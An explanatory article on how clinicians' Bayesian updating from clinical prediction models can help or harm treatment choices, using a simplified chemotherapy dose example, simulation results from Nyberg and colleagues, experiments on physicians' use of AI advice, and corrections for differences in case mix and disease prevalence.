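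The clinician must choose between 10 and 20 units for the new patient, and gives 20 only if the higher dose adds at least five months. The simplified calculation below is based on the paper's equations. It ignores chance variation and assumes that the clinician is wrong about the effect but right, and certain, about everything else.

Suppose the clinician believes that the effect is only 0.3 months per unit. They expect the ten additional units to add 3 months, which is below the threshold, so without the model they would give 10 units. They would also expect the model to predict 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.6 months for a patient who weighs 80. When it predicts 16, they have to find an effect that fits:

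16 = 4 + effect × (10 + believed extra dose)

The clinician correctly believes that the extra dose averaged 2 units, so the effect must be 12 ÷ 12 = 1.

| | Without the prediction | With the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Believed effect of one unit | 0.3 months | 1 month |
| Expected gain from 20 units instead of 10 | 3 months | 10 months |
| Dose given | 10 units | 20 units |
| Patient's true expected survival | 14 months | 24 months |

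The prediction adds ten months to the patient's expected survival, even though the model has no information about chemotherapy. This is consistent with the earlier proof about perfectly calibrated models, because the clinician supplied the missing fact, the dose that past patients received. A clinician who was wrong about that dose would get the wrong effect from the same equation, and the support could then become harmful.

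Correcting a belief helps the patient only if it changes the decision. A clinician who thought the effect was 0.7 would also learn that it is 1, but would have given 20 units anyway because they already expected a gain of 7 months.

Ignoring chance variation makes little difference in this example because the model is based on 1,000 patients. If its developers drew a new sample of the same size and fitted the line again, the prediction for a patient who weighs 80 would typically change by about 0.03 months, or one day. With a sample of ten patients, it would typically change by about ten days. The clinician needs to know the sample size because a surprising prediction from a small sample could be due to chance, which makes it weaker evidence that their beliefs are wrong.

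The assumption that the clinician is certain about past doses matters more. Suppose they are fairly sure that the effect is close to 0.3 (standard deviation 0.1) but less sure that the extra dose averaged 2 units (standard deviation 1). They then attribute part of the surprise to the dose. The most probable combination after the update is an effect of about 0.8 and an extra dose of about 5 units. Both figures are wrong, but the clinician now expects a gain of about 8 months and still makes the better choice.

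Nyberg and colleagues' full simulations, in which the clinician is uncertain about several things at once, show the same kind of correction. When the clinician's other beliefs were accurate, the prediction largely corrected a wrong belief about the effect over a wide range of starting values. This remained true when the model used between 2 and 32 patient characteristics instead of one.

The example also relies on the strong assumption that every unit of the drug is equally beneficial, however high the dose. The clinician needs this assumption to estimate survival at 20 units, because hardly any past patient can have received that much. By the paper's equations, past doses averaged 12 units with a standard deviation of about 1.6. A real drug might stop helping, or become dangerous, well before 20 units. The simulation cannot reveal errors from this assumption because the true survival of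 24 months comes from the same equations.

### Two explanations for a surprising prediction

A clinician who is unsure about both the treatment's effect and its past use can explain a surprising prediction in two ways. In the second scenario from Nyberg and colleagues, the model predicts two months, which is shorter than the clinician expected. This could mean that the treatment is weak, which is a reason to withhold it. It could also mean that some past patients went untreated, in which case the treatment may still help.

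The chemotherapy equations show how these explanations compete. Suppose that the model had predicted 8 months for the patient who weighs 80, instead of 16. Without chemotherapy such a patient lives for 4 months, so the drug must have added 4 months on average in past patients. Any combination in which effect × average dose = 4 fits the prediction equally well:

| Average past dose | Effect of one unit | Gain from 20 units instead of 10 | Choice |
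|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 0.33 months | 3.3 months | 10 units |
| 10 units | 0.4 months | 4 months | 10 units |
| 6 units | 0.67 months | 6.7 months | 20 units |
| 4 units | 1 month | 10 months | 20 units |

The prediction cannot show which row is correct, so which one the clinician finds most probable depends on their prior beliefs. A clinician who was sure that past patients received about 12 units will conclude that the drug is weak. One who was sure of the drug's effect, perhaps from a randomised trial, will conclude that past doctors gave much less of it than the protocol required.

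The update also links the clinician's previously separate beliefs about the drug's effect and the average past dose, because the effect and dose must now multiply to 4. If a colleague mentions that past patients received 12 units on average, the clinician has to conclude that the effect is a third of a month per unit. If the colleague says 4 units, the effect must be a full month per unit. The two beliefs are now negatively correlated, meaning that a higher past dose implies a weaker effect. Nyberg and colleagues found this correlation when they simulated a clinician who saw a prediction that did not match their expectations.

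A similar pattern in reasoning about causes is called "explaining away". If a patient's fever could come from influenza or a urinary infection, a positive influenza test makes the urinary infection less likely. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) sets out when this applies to causes that are either present or absent. The pattern can reverse when two causes have to act together. For example, someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect a source of ignition.

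The benefit also depends on dose and effect together, since a drug adds nothing if the dose is zero or if it does not work. But because the prediction fixes the size of the benefit, the more of the drug the clinician believes past patients received, the less effective they should believe it is. If the clinician had learned only that past patients gained something from the drug, they might have become more confident both that it worked and that patients had received a substantial dose.

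The clinician can use the decision rule without settling on one explanation. Weight and past dosing affect the outlook equally under both doses, so they cancel out, and the estimated benefit of giving 20 units instead of 10 is ten times the clinician's average estimate of the effect per unit. Suppose that after the prediction of 8 months they think there is a 60% chance that the average dose was 12 units and a 40% chance that it was 4. Their average estimate is then 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 months per unit. The expected gain is 6 months, so they should give 20 units, although the more probable explanation alone would favour 10.

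A prediction for another patient could help the clinician tell the explanations apart. By the same equations, the model would predict about 6.8 months for a patient who weighs 100 if the effect is 0.33, but 8.5 months if it is 1. The predictions differ because the protocol gave heavier patients more of the drug, and the extra units add more survival if the drug is strong. The comparison works only because the clinician in the example knows exactly how weight affects survival and how the protocol tied dose to weight. If doses had not depended on weight, the model would predict 6 months for the heavier patient under both explanations, so the clinician would learn nothing new from it. Nyberg and colleagues simulated clinicians who each see one prediction, and left repeated learning for future work.

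### Replacing 1,000 past patients with two random numbers

The full update is much harder to compute than these examples suggest. The prediction depends on 1,000 past patients whom the clinician never sees, each with an unknown weight, extra dose and chance variation in survival. A direct simulation has to include these 3,000 random values as well as the clinician's beliefs about the population.

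Nyberg and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method that explores the plausible combinations of all the unknown quantities through a long series of moves. According to *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Inference of Marginalized Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (Lai, Domke and Sheldon, 2024), the computation it requires is roughly proportional to the number of unknowns raised to the power 5/4. By that rule, cutting the number from about 3,000 to about ten reduces the computation more than a thousandfold. Having many unknowns can also make the method unreliable. When one quantity controls how widely many others vary, the plausible combinations can form a funnel with a narrow neck, which the program explores poorly. Lai and colleagues removed some of the unknowns algebraically in a related family of models and found that this helped in every case they tried.

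Nyberg and colleagues proved a theorem that does the same for the clinician's update. When the clinician sees a single prediction, two random numbers can replace all 3,000 values without any approximation. The clinician sees only the prediction, so different sets of past patients that would lead to the same prediction are interchangeable. It is enough to know how far the prediction is likely to stray, by chance, from the true average outcome under past care. For a model fitted to n patients, the variance of that error is

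σ² × (1/n + R/T),

where σ² is the variance in past outcomes that the patients' characteristics do not explain. R and T are the two random numbers. With one characteristic, such as weight, R measures how far the new patient is from the average of the past patients, and T measures how much the past patients differed from one another. The error tends to be larger for an unusual patient, or when the past patients were all alike, because the data then show less clearly where the line should run.

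The saving grows with the number of characteristics in the model. The table gives the number of random values needed to represent 1,000 past patients. The middle column comes from a more general result in the same paper. That result preserves the whole fitted model, so it also covers several predictions from the same model.

| Patient characteristics | Simulating every patient | Preserving the whole fitted model | Preserving one prediction |
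|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 26 | 2 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 76 | 2 |

The theorem holds only if treatment and outcome follow linear equations and the effect of treatment does not vary with the patient's characteristics. Every quantity must be continuous, like a dose or a weight, and the random variation must be normally distributed and independent from one patient to the next. The developers must have fitted the model by ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line by minimizing squared errors, using at least two more patients than there are characteristics. The new patient must not be in the training data. The clinician must know the form of the equations, the causes and effects they describe, the sample size, the model's inputs and the fitting method.

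The shortcut made it practical to study many different clinicians. To find out when a belief leads to harm, researchers have to repeat the whole update for a range of beliefs and compare the resulting decisions. A February 2026 version of the paper, which used an earlier form of the shortcut, reports 4,000 runs, each drawing 4,000 samples of the clinician's updated beliefs. The researchers also designed a check to compare the beliefs produced using the shortcut with those produced by simulating every past patient.

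Many real clinical models do not meet the theorem's assumptions. For example, a model that predicts whether a patient will die within a year has a yes-or-no outcome, not a continuous one. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of these computing methods, notes that the hidden quantities cannot be removed exactly from most survival models, because those models do not follow normal distributions. The chemotherapy example avoids this difficulty by treating months of survival as normally distributed. The 2-Step Agent can also describe more realistic models, but researchers would have to simulate every past patient or find another shortcut.

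## How one wrong belief makes support worse than none

In the chemotherapy example, a prediction of 16 months helped a clinician who underestimated the drug's effect but knew how much of it past patients had received. Now suppose a second clinician treats the same patient, who weighs 80. This clinician correctly believes that each unit of the drug adds one month of survival, but is certain that past doctors gave an average of 20 units more than the protocol required, when the true figure was 2.

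Without the model, this mistake is harmless because the clinician's choice doesn't depend on what past patients received. The clinician expects the patient to live ten months longer with 20 units than with 10. That is well above the five-month threshold, so they give 20 units, and the patient can expect to live for 24 months.

With the model, the clinician has to make sense of the prediction. The protocol dose for this weight is 10 units, so they think that similar past patients received 30 units on average and lived for 4 + 30 = 34 months. The model predicts 16. Since they have no doubts about the dose, they conclude that the drug is weaker than they thought:

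16 = 4 + effect × (10 + 20), so effect = 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 months per unit

| | Without the prediction | With the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Believed effect of one unit | 1 month | 0.4 months |
| Expected gain from 20 units instead of 10 | 10 months | 4 months |
| Dose given | 20 units | 10 units |
| Patient's true expected survival | 24 months | 14 months |

The support reduces the patient's expected survival by ten months. The patient also avoids the burden of the higher dose, which is equivalent to five months of survival under the clinician's threshold, so the net loss is equivalent to about five months. Like the earlier example, this is a simplified calculation from the equations of Nyberg and colleagues.

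### Four premises

The argument that a mistaken belief about past treatment can make support harmful has four premises:

1. The prediction reflects the treatment that past patients received.
2. The clinician has a belief about that treatment, and the belief is wrong.
3. The clinician revises their estimate of the treatment's effect to fit the prediction.
4. The revision moves the estimate across the decision threshold, from the better choice to the worse one.

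The most secure of these claims is that predictions reflect past treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues quote two researchers who wrote in 1987 that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". Larger datasets and more flexible methods do not change this. Van Geloven and colleagues call such problems structural and say that computing power cannot solve them.

Many clinicians may never have thought about how doctors treated the patients in a model's training data, but nobody can draw a conclusion about treatment from a prognosis without assuming something about that past treatment. A clinician who reads 16 months as survival without chemotherapy is assuming that the past dose was zero. Official approval of a model doesn't show whether this assumption is right. Van Geloven and colleagues note that a model may meet the American Joint Committee on Cancer's criteria for prediction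 models used in cancer care with or without treatment as an input. Nyberg and colleagues chose the mistaken beliefs in their simulations and did not survey clinicians, so their results don't show how often clinicians are wrong or by how much.

The least realistic premise is that doctors revise their view of a treatment to fit a prediction. Real doctors might ignore the prediction, or use it only to plan care.

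Whether the revision changes the decision depends on the numbers. The table shows what the clinician would infer from the same prediction of 16 months under different beliefs about the extra dose.

| Believed extra dose | Believed average past dose | Inferred effect of one unit | Expected gain | Dose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 10 units | 1.2 months | 12 months | 20 units |
| 2 units (true) | 12 units | 1 month | 10 months | 20 units |
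| 8 units | 18 units | 0.67 months | 6.7 months | 20 units |
| 14 units | 24 units | 0.5 months | 5 months | Borderline |
| 20 units | 30 units | 0.4 months | 4 months | 10 units |

The clinician's choice changes when they believe the extra dose was about 14 units or more. A clinician who believes the extra dose was 8 units underestimates the drug's effect by a third, but still gives the same dose as a clinician whose belief is correct.

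There is a simple rule behind the table:

inferred gain = true gain × (true average past dose ÷ believed average past dose)

The clinician switches to the lower dose if they overestimate the past dose by a factor greater than the true gain divided by the threshold. Here that factor is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, which is a large error. If 20 units added only six months compared with 10, an overestimate of just over 20% would be enough. Close decisions are therefore the easiest to change, although less is at stake in them. The same rule applies to treatments that patients either receive or don't, such as an operation. A clinician who thinks every past patient had the operation, when only half did, will infer half its true benefit.

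Support also does harm only if the clinician would have made the better choice alone. A clinician might think that the effect is 0.3 months per unit and that the extra dose averaged 8 units. Both beliefs are wrong, and without the model this clinician would give 10 units. The prediction of 16 months raises their estimate to 0.67 months per unit, which is still too low but high enough for them to give 20 units, so the support helps them even though they misunderstand the training population.

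Underestimating past treatment leads to the opposite error, overtreatment. Suppose the drug's true effect is only 0.3 months per unit, so the model predicts 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.6 months. Without the model, a clinician who roughly knows the effect would give 10 units, because ten more would add only three months. But if they are sure that past patients received 6 units on average, they will infer from the prediction an effect of 3.6 ÷ 6 = 0.6 and give 20. The patient lives three months longer but bears an added burden that the clinician considers equivalent to losing five months of life. A study that counted only survival would record this as a success for the model.

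### Results of the simulations

In Nyberg and colleagues' full simulations, the model is again based on 1,000 past patients, but the clinicians are uncertain about several things at once. The researchers shifted one belief at a time away from the truth, kept the others centred on the true values and ran each setting 50 times. In each run, a clinician saw one new patient and chose between 10 and 20 units. The researchers then compared the expected outcomes of the choices made with and without the model's prediction.

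As in the simplified example, a mistaken belief about past treatment did not affect clinicians without support. With support, it moved their estimate of the benefit away from the truth, but patients fared worse only in the settings where that estimate fell below the threshold. The simulations also reproduced the opposite decisions of the two oncologists in the opening thought experiment. For a patient who weighed 80 and had a poor prognosis, a clinician who believed that the extra dose had averaged 0 units chose the high dose, and one who believed that it had averaged 20 chose the low dose.

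The support could also make clinicians more confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose that a clinician thinks the effect is about 1 month per unit but is very unsure (standard deviation 1), and believes that the extra dose averaged 20 units (standard deviation 1). Under the simplified equations, before seeing the prediction they expect the higher dose to add ten months, which is the correct average, with a standard deviation of ten months. Afterwards they wrongly expect it to add four months, with a standard deviation of about four days.

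This harm comes from the same reasoning that let clinicians correct a mistaken belief about the drug's effect when their other beliefs were accurate. When a prediction surprises clinicians, they infer that something they believe is wrong, and they mostly change the belief they hold least firmly. This corrects the error if that belief is the mistaken one, but if they hold the mistaken belief firmly, they give up a true one instead.

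A mistaken belief about outcome levels, which in the chemotherapy equations means how long patients live for reasons unrelated to the drug, was also harmful. A patient who weighs 80 lives for 4 months without chemotherapy. Suppose a clinician believes it is 11 months and is right about past doses. They will credit the drug with only 16 − 11 = 5 months, spread over 12 units. That gives an effect of 0.42 and an expected gain of 4.2 months, so they choose the lower dose. The choice flips at a believed untreated survival of 10 months. Above 16 months, the clinician would conclude that the drug shortens life. Without support, the same clinician would have given 20 units, because untreated survival is the same under both options and cancels out.

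Any wrong belief that a clinician uses to explain the prediction can distort their view of the drug, whether the belief is about past treatment or about which patients were in the training data.

Nyberg and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on using a model with only one patient characteristic, weight. They repeated the simulations with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characteristics, scaling down the influence of the extra ones to keep the total variation between patients the same. Clinicians with a mistaken belief about past treatment or outcome levels started with the right estimate of the benefit, so that any error afterwards came from the update. These mistaken beliefs still pulled the estimate away from the truth, and the number of characteristics made no visible difference. The researchers suspect that this is because 1,000 patients are plenty for fitting a model with 32 characteristics,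 but they did not test the explanation.

Another check used a deliberately flawed model, a line forced through zero. The paper's equations imply that such a line predicts 19.7 months for a patient who weighs 100, when the true average is 16.5. The framework assumes that the clinician knows the model's form and can allow for the flaw. Again, a mistaken belief about past treatment could cause harm, while one about the effect was largely corrected.

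### Would a better-calibrated model help?

A more accurate model would not prevent the harm. In the earlier example of two possible worlds, the same perfectly calibrated model fits both, although the treatment helps in one and harms in the other.

Nyberg and colleagues use the example to show how updating a belief can cause harm. A patient's average outcome is x plus the effect per unit of treatment times the dose, where x is a known characteristic. The effect is actually 1, and past doctors gave an average dose of 1. For a patient with x = 1, the clinician can give a dose of 0 or 1, and will give 1 if they expect it to improve the outcome by more than 0.5. Their prior belief about the effect has a mean of 1, which is correct, and a standard deviation of 1, so they would give the dose without the model. But they are wrongly certain that past doctors gave an average dose of −1.

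The model predicts an outcome of 2, which is the true average for such patients under past care. To the clinician, this means

2 = 1 + effect × (−1), so effect = −1

The clinician concludes that the treatment is harmful and withholds it, which lowers the patient's expected outcome from 2 to 1. With the correct average dose, the same calculation would have given an effect of 1. The calculation is exact if the model has unlimited training data and the clinician is certain about past doses.

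In some cases, a larger training set could make matters worse, because the clinician can no longer attribute part of a surprising prediction to chance and so has to revise their view of the treatment more.

### Firm evidence and healthy doubt

An oncologist's opinion of a drug often comes from randomised trials, so it would seem odd for them to abandon that opinion because of an indirect inference from a survival prediction. An oncologist who expected a prediction of 34 months and saw 16 might also wonder whether they had misunderstood the training data. Both reactions would reduce the harm, and Bayesian updating allows for both. How much they reduce it depends on how firmly the clinician holds their beliefs about the drug and the training data.

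Suppose trials have convinced the clinician that the effect is close to 1 month per unit, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The clinician still believes the extra dose averaged 20 units. The next table gives the most probable explanation of the 16-month prediction for different levels of confidence in that average, again using the simplified calculation.

| Standard deviation of belief about extra dose | Most probable effect | Expected gain | Dose given |
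|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units (certain) | 0.40 months | 4.0 months | 10 units |
| 1 unit | 0.41 months | 4.1 months | 10 units |
| 2 units | 0.46 months | 4.6 months | 10 units |
| 3 units | 0.63 months | 6.3 months | 20 units |
| 5 units | 0.90 months | 9.0 months | 20 units |

A clinician who is nearly sure about past care can still be misled despite good trial evidence. If their estimate of the extra dose has a standard deviation of 1 unit, keeping the effect at 1 would mean accepting that past doses were 18 units lower than they thought, an error of 18 standard deviations. Lowering the effect to 0.4 means accepting an error of 6 standard deviations in the trial evidence, which is also very unlikely, but much less so. To keep giving 20 units, this clinician would need trial evidence more than twice as precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

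Moderate doubt about the training data is more effective. Once the standard deviation for the extra dose exceeds about 2.4 units, the clinician attributes enough of the surprise to that dose to keep giving 20 units. A clinician with a standard deviation of 2.4 units is still fairly confident for someone who has never seen the records.

A clinician with little evidence about the drug may not notice that anything is wrong. If their standard deviation for the effect is 1 month per unit, they expect a prediction of 34 months, give or take 30, so 16 does not surprise them. The danger is therefore greatest when evidence about a treatment's effect is weak and many clinicians share a mistaken idea of what usual care was. When trials have measured the effect well, clinicians have less to learn about it from a prognosis. Even then, they may doubt that a trial's result applies to a patient the trial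 would have excluded, and that doubt makes their belief easier to shift.

### Real clinicians and Bayes' rule

Doctors do not reason like the clinician in the framework. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree when they answered questions about clinical scenarios. One scenario concerned a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. If a scan detects 85% of fractures but is also positive in 25% of patients without one, a positive result raises the probability of a fracture from 5% to only about 15%. Someone who ignores the initial 5% will think a fracture is far more likely.

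Experiments with AI predictions also find departures from Bayes' rule. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to assess invented patients for a possible urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a further result. Some were told that the result came from a dipstick urine test and others that it came from an equally accurate AI tool. Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

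Physicians who did use the AI result responded too weakly when it was negative, prescribing more antibiotics than after a negative dipstick test. The dipstick misses few infections but gives many false alarms, so a negative result is more informative than a positive one. Physicians allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI. Because physicians interpret the dipstick correctly, a general inability to reason about probabilities is a poor explanation. Huang and colleagues point instead to rules that physicians have learned for interpreting the dipstick but not the AI.

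Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists AI predictions about chest X-rays. The predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but did not improve their diagnoses on average. They made diagnoses better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP (2026)* (DGP means "data-generating process"), another experiment on AI recommendations, people also gave the AI too little weight.

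The physicians and radiologists in these experiments judged whether a patient had a disease. The researchers did not ask whether a prediction had changed the doctors' opinion of a treatment, so the experiments do not test the premise about how doctors revise their opinion of a treatment's effect. However, the results make it doubtful that doctors would revise that opinion as fully as the framework assumes.

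A partial revision can be safer than a full one. The clinician who starts with an effect of 1 and should infer 0.4 will give the lower dose only if they move at least five-sixths of the way. If, for illustration, they move 59% of the way, based on the 41% shortfall in the Danish experiment, they end up at 0.65 and still give 20 units. With the same shortfall, the clinician who starts at 0.3 and should infer 1 ends up at 0.71 and also gives 20. In this example, partial revision prevents the harm and preserves the benefit, but with a different threshold it could allow the harm and lose the benefit.

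Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving an AI too little weight cannot by itself make a diagnosis worse on average, but ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and one's own can. They leave open whether their radiologists updated their beliefs incorrectly or did so correctly from a wrong idea of how the AI worked. In the second case, the radiologists' mistake would resemble the one Nyberg and colleagues describe, but concern the AI's information rather than past treatment.

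In the framework, even a clinician who reasons perfectly can do harm, so teaching clinicians to reason better about probabilities would not be enough to prevent it. Some real clinicians may instead use shortcuts that the framework does not describe and that cause harm in other ways, such as assuming that every patient with a short predicted survival is beyond help.

### One prediction and simulated patients

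The researchers simulated all the patients and calculated their outcomes from the same equations that generated the training data. They also chose the range of mistaken beliefs to test. The share of settings in which support did harm is therefore not an estimate of how often it harms real patients. The drug had the same effect on everyone, so the simulations could not show whether a mistaken belief does more harm to some kinds of patient than to others.

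Each simulated clinician saw only one prediction, whereas a real one might use a model every week. In the chemotherapy example, a second prediction could expose the mistake. After seeing 16 months for the patient who weighs 80, the clinician who believes in an extra dose of 20 units and an effect of 0.4 would expect the model to predict 15 months for a patient who weighs 100. It predicts 16.5. The half-month difference between the two predictions reflects 20 units of extra weight, so

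0.5 = 20 × (0.125 × effect − 0.1)

This gives an effect of 1, and the first prediction then implies an extra dose of 2 units. But the clinician must know exactly how weight affects survival and dosing, and must also be willing to question their belief about the past dose. A clinician who is absolutely certain of that belief will never correct it, however many predictions they see.

The clinician could also learn from their own patients. They concluded that the effect is 0.4, so they expect a patient who weighs 80 and receives 10 units to live for 8 months, but such patients live for 14 months on average. In the simulation, survival hardly varies among patients with the same weight and dose, so a single patient would reveal the error. But real survival times vary widely and take months or years to observe, and a clinician whose patients do better than expected may credit the lower dose.

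## Beliefs about which patients the model was trained on

A clinician who knows exactly how doctors treated the patients in a model's training data can still be wrong about who those patients were. They may wrongly assume that the data included patients like the one in front of them or that the outcome was as common as it is in their own clinic, or they may misjudge how age, weight and other characteristics were distributed. These separate beliefs about case mix cause different errors.

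### Whether the data included similar patients

A formula returns a number for any values a user enters, unless its developers have programmed it to withhold some predictions. Suppose a model is based on people aged 40 to 70, whose risk of an event rose steadily from 5% at 40 to 14% at 70. For a 90-year-old, the model would predict a risk of 20%. It was based on no patients of that age, so this figure rests only on the assumption that risk keeps rising at the same rate. A clinician might still take it to mean that one in five past patients aged 90 had the event.

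Having a few similar patients in the training data may not help if the model cannot distinguish them from the rest. Suppose that 1,000 past patients had the same recorded characteristics, but 50 belonged to a group with a 30% risk and the other 950 had a 10% risk. A model with no input for the group would predict 11% for all of them. A clinician treating someone from the smaller group could correctly believe that the data included such patients, but the prediction would still be far below this patient's 30% risk. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* that models trained mainly on white patients may perform worse for other racial or ethnic groups. They also cite an algorithm for predicting rheumatoid arthritis outcomes, whose c statistic fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net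 hospital.

The way patients enter a dataset can exclude people a clinician would expect it to include. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million test results from four American academic medical centres to build research models that estimate whether an antibiotic will work before the laboratory results arrive. Each test result concerned a microbe grown from a patient's sample, so the models' probabilities apply to patients whose samples grow something, which a doctor does not yet know when choosing an antibiotic.

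The patients in a model's data may also have been at a different stage of care from the clinician's own. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported a c statistic of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. In another study, the figure was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. A clinician hoping for a warning before anyone suspects sepsis could easily assume that the higher figures apply. An updated version of the model held up well in a similar check, scoring 0.80 to 0.90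 instead of 0.82 to 0.92.

A clinician can also ignore a sound prediction because they wrongly believe the training data lacked patients like theirs. How physicians respond when told that such patients were missing is a separate question.

### Correcting for how common the outcome was

Training data often contain a much larger share of patients with a rare disease than a clinic sees. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that this happens when researchers recruit separate groups of people with and without the disease, or resample their data to make the groups closer in size.

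Suppose a model's training data contained 1,000 people with a disease and 1,000 without it. A new patient's symptoms and test results match those of 400 people with the disease and 100 without it. The model therefore gives a probability of disease of 400 out of 500, or 80%. Now suppose the patient attends a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease. Of every 1,000 patients there, 50 have it and 950 do not. If the same proportions of each group have these symptoms and results, that is 20 patients with the disease and 95 without it. The patient's probability is then 20 out of 115, or about 17%.

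The same correction can be written with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of disease in the clinic ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

Here the predicted odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, the odds in the clinic are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053, and the odds in the training data are 1. The corrected odds are 0.21, again a probability of about 17%. The table shows the formula applied to other predictions from the same model.

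| Model's prediction | Corrected for a clinic where 5% have the disease |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If a clinician assumes the disease was as rare in the training data as it is in the clinic, they will read a model output of 80% as near-certainty and may order an invasive test or start treatment. The error is small only when the output is close to 0% or 100%.

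The formula assumes that only the frequency of the disease differs between the two places. People with the disease must have the same mix of symptoms and results in both places, and so must people without it. This would not hold if, for example, the training data came from a specialist hospital where the disease was more advanced and its signs were clearer. The correction also does not remove the model's errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) stays the same size after correction, although the error in the probability may grow or shrink. If the model predicted 80% when it should have predicted 90%, the corrected figure would be 17% when it should be 32%, so an error of 10 percentage points would become one of 15.

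The clinician needs to know both frequencies, and either can be hard to find. The frequency may vary even within one hospital. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study in which the share of *E. coli* susceptible to ciprofloxacin ranged from 64.5% in one unit to 95.1% in another. A general-purpose model not trained for the task has no training frequency to look up. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) instead uses the average of the model's own predictions over a set of example cases. In simulations, this estimate became less accurate as the model's calibration worsened, but correcting with it was still much better than not correcting at all.

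A hospital can use its own patients' outcomes instead of a training frequency. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a method that multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, chosen so that the average prediction matches the observed frequency. This method needs patients whose outcomes are already known, so for a model that predicts events within two years, the hospital has to use records at least two years old or wait for new ones. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which examined 30 medical image classification tasks, also recommends estimating the local frequency before recalibrating a model and choosing a decision threshold.

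### When correcting makes a prediction worse

Some developers have already made the correction. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* describes models for predicting low blood sodium in older adults. The researchers developed the models on data in which 20% of people had the condition, then adjusted the predictions to the real frequency of about 0.11%. A reader who knew about the 20% but not the adjustment might correct the predictions again, which would turn a correct prediction of 0.5%, or 1 in 200, into about 1 in 45,000. In the earlier example, a second correction would reduce the 17% to about 1%, and the clinician might dismiss a patient who needed a test.

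For a prognostic model, even a single correction can be a mistake. Suppose a model predicts death within a year, and the risk is 10% for patients with mild disease and 40% for those with severe disease. Half the training population had severe disease, so 25% died. At a referral centre, 90% of patients have severe disease and 37% die. A doctor there who notices the higher death rate and applies the odds formula will raise the prediction for a patient with severe disease from 40% to 54%. But that patient's risk is still 40%. More patients die at the referral centre because more of them are severely ill, and the model already accounts for severity.

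In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that the effect of a change in case mix depends on whether a model predicts causes from effects or effects from causes. A diagnostic model infers a disease from the symptoms it causes, so a change in case mix is a change in how common the disease is. This disturbs the model's calibration but leaves its discrimination intact. A prognostic model usually predicts a later outcome from causes such as age, so a change in case mix is a change in the patients' characteristics. This alters discrimination, but a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated.

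Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on published evaluations of cardiovascular models. As predicted, discrimination varied more between datasets for prognostic models than for diagnostic models. The comparison is weak, however, because only 16 of the 1,170 evaluations concerned diagnostic models. It also did not cover calibration, which matters more than discrimination for deciding whether to correct a prediction.

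The theory assumes that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk everywhere, but differences in treatment can make that false. Finlayson and colleagues cite research in England which found that predictions of cardiovascular risk had become miscalibrated over time, probably because more people were taking statins. A doctor who sees fewer heart attacks than a model predicts therefore needs to know the reason. If the patients are healthier in ways that the model's inputs capture, the predictions need no correction. If more patients are taking statins, lowering the predictions would make them match the risk under current care again, but they would understate the risk without statins even more, the same problem as with QRISK3.

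Lasko and colleagues consider differences in disease frequency easy to handle, at least in simple models. They expect more trouble from local practices, such as which tests doctors order and when, because these affect the records in ways that no single correction factor can fix.

### An experiment with skewed training data

An online experiment by von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), reported in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, bears on whether people notice when a model's training data had an unrealistic mix of diseases. They asked 46 adults in the United Kingdom to decide whether invented patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms. They told participants that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe, but told them nothing about the training data.

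Each participant used each of two AI tools for 60 patients, giving an answer before and after seeing the tool's diagnosis. One tool was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease, and the other on cases that were about 90% dengue. In tests on the same data, the tools were right 82% and 73% of the time, respectively, but the researchers selected the cases so that half of each tool's advice was wrong.

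| Average share of such cases | Balanced tool | Mostly dengue tool |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's first answer was wrong and they switched to correct advice | 55% | 12% |
| Participant's first answer was right and they kept it despite wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

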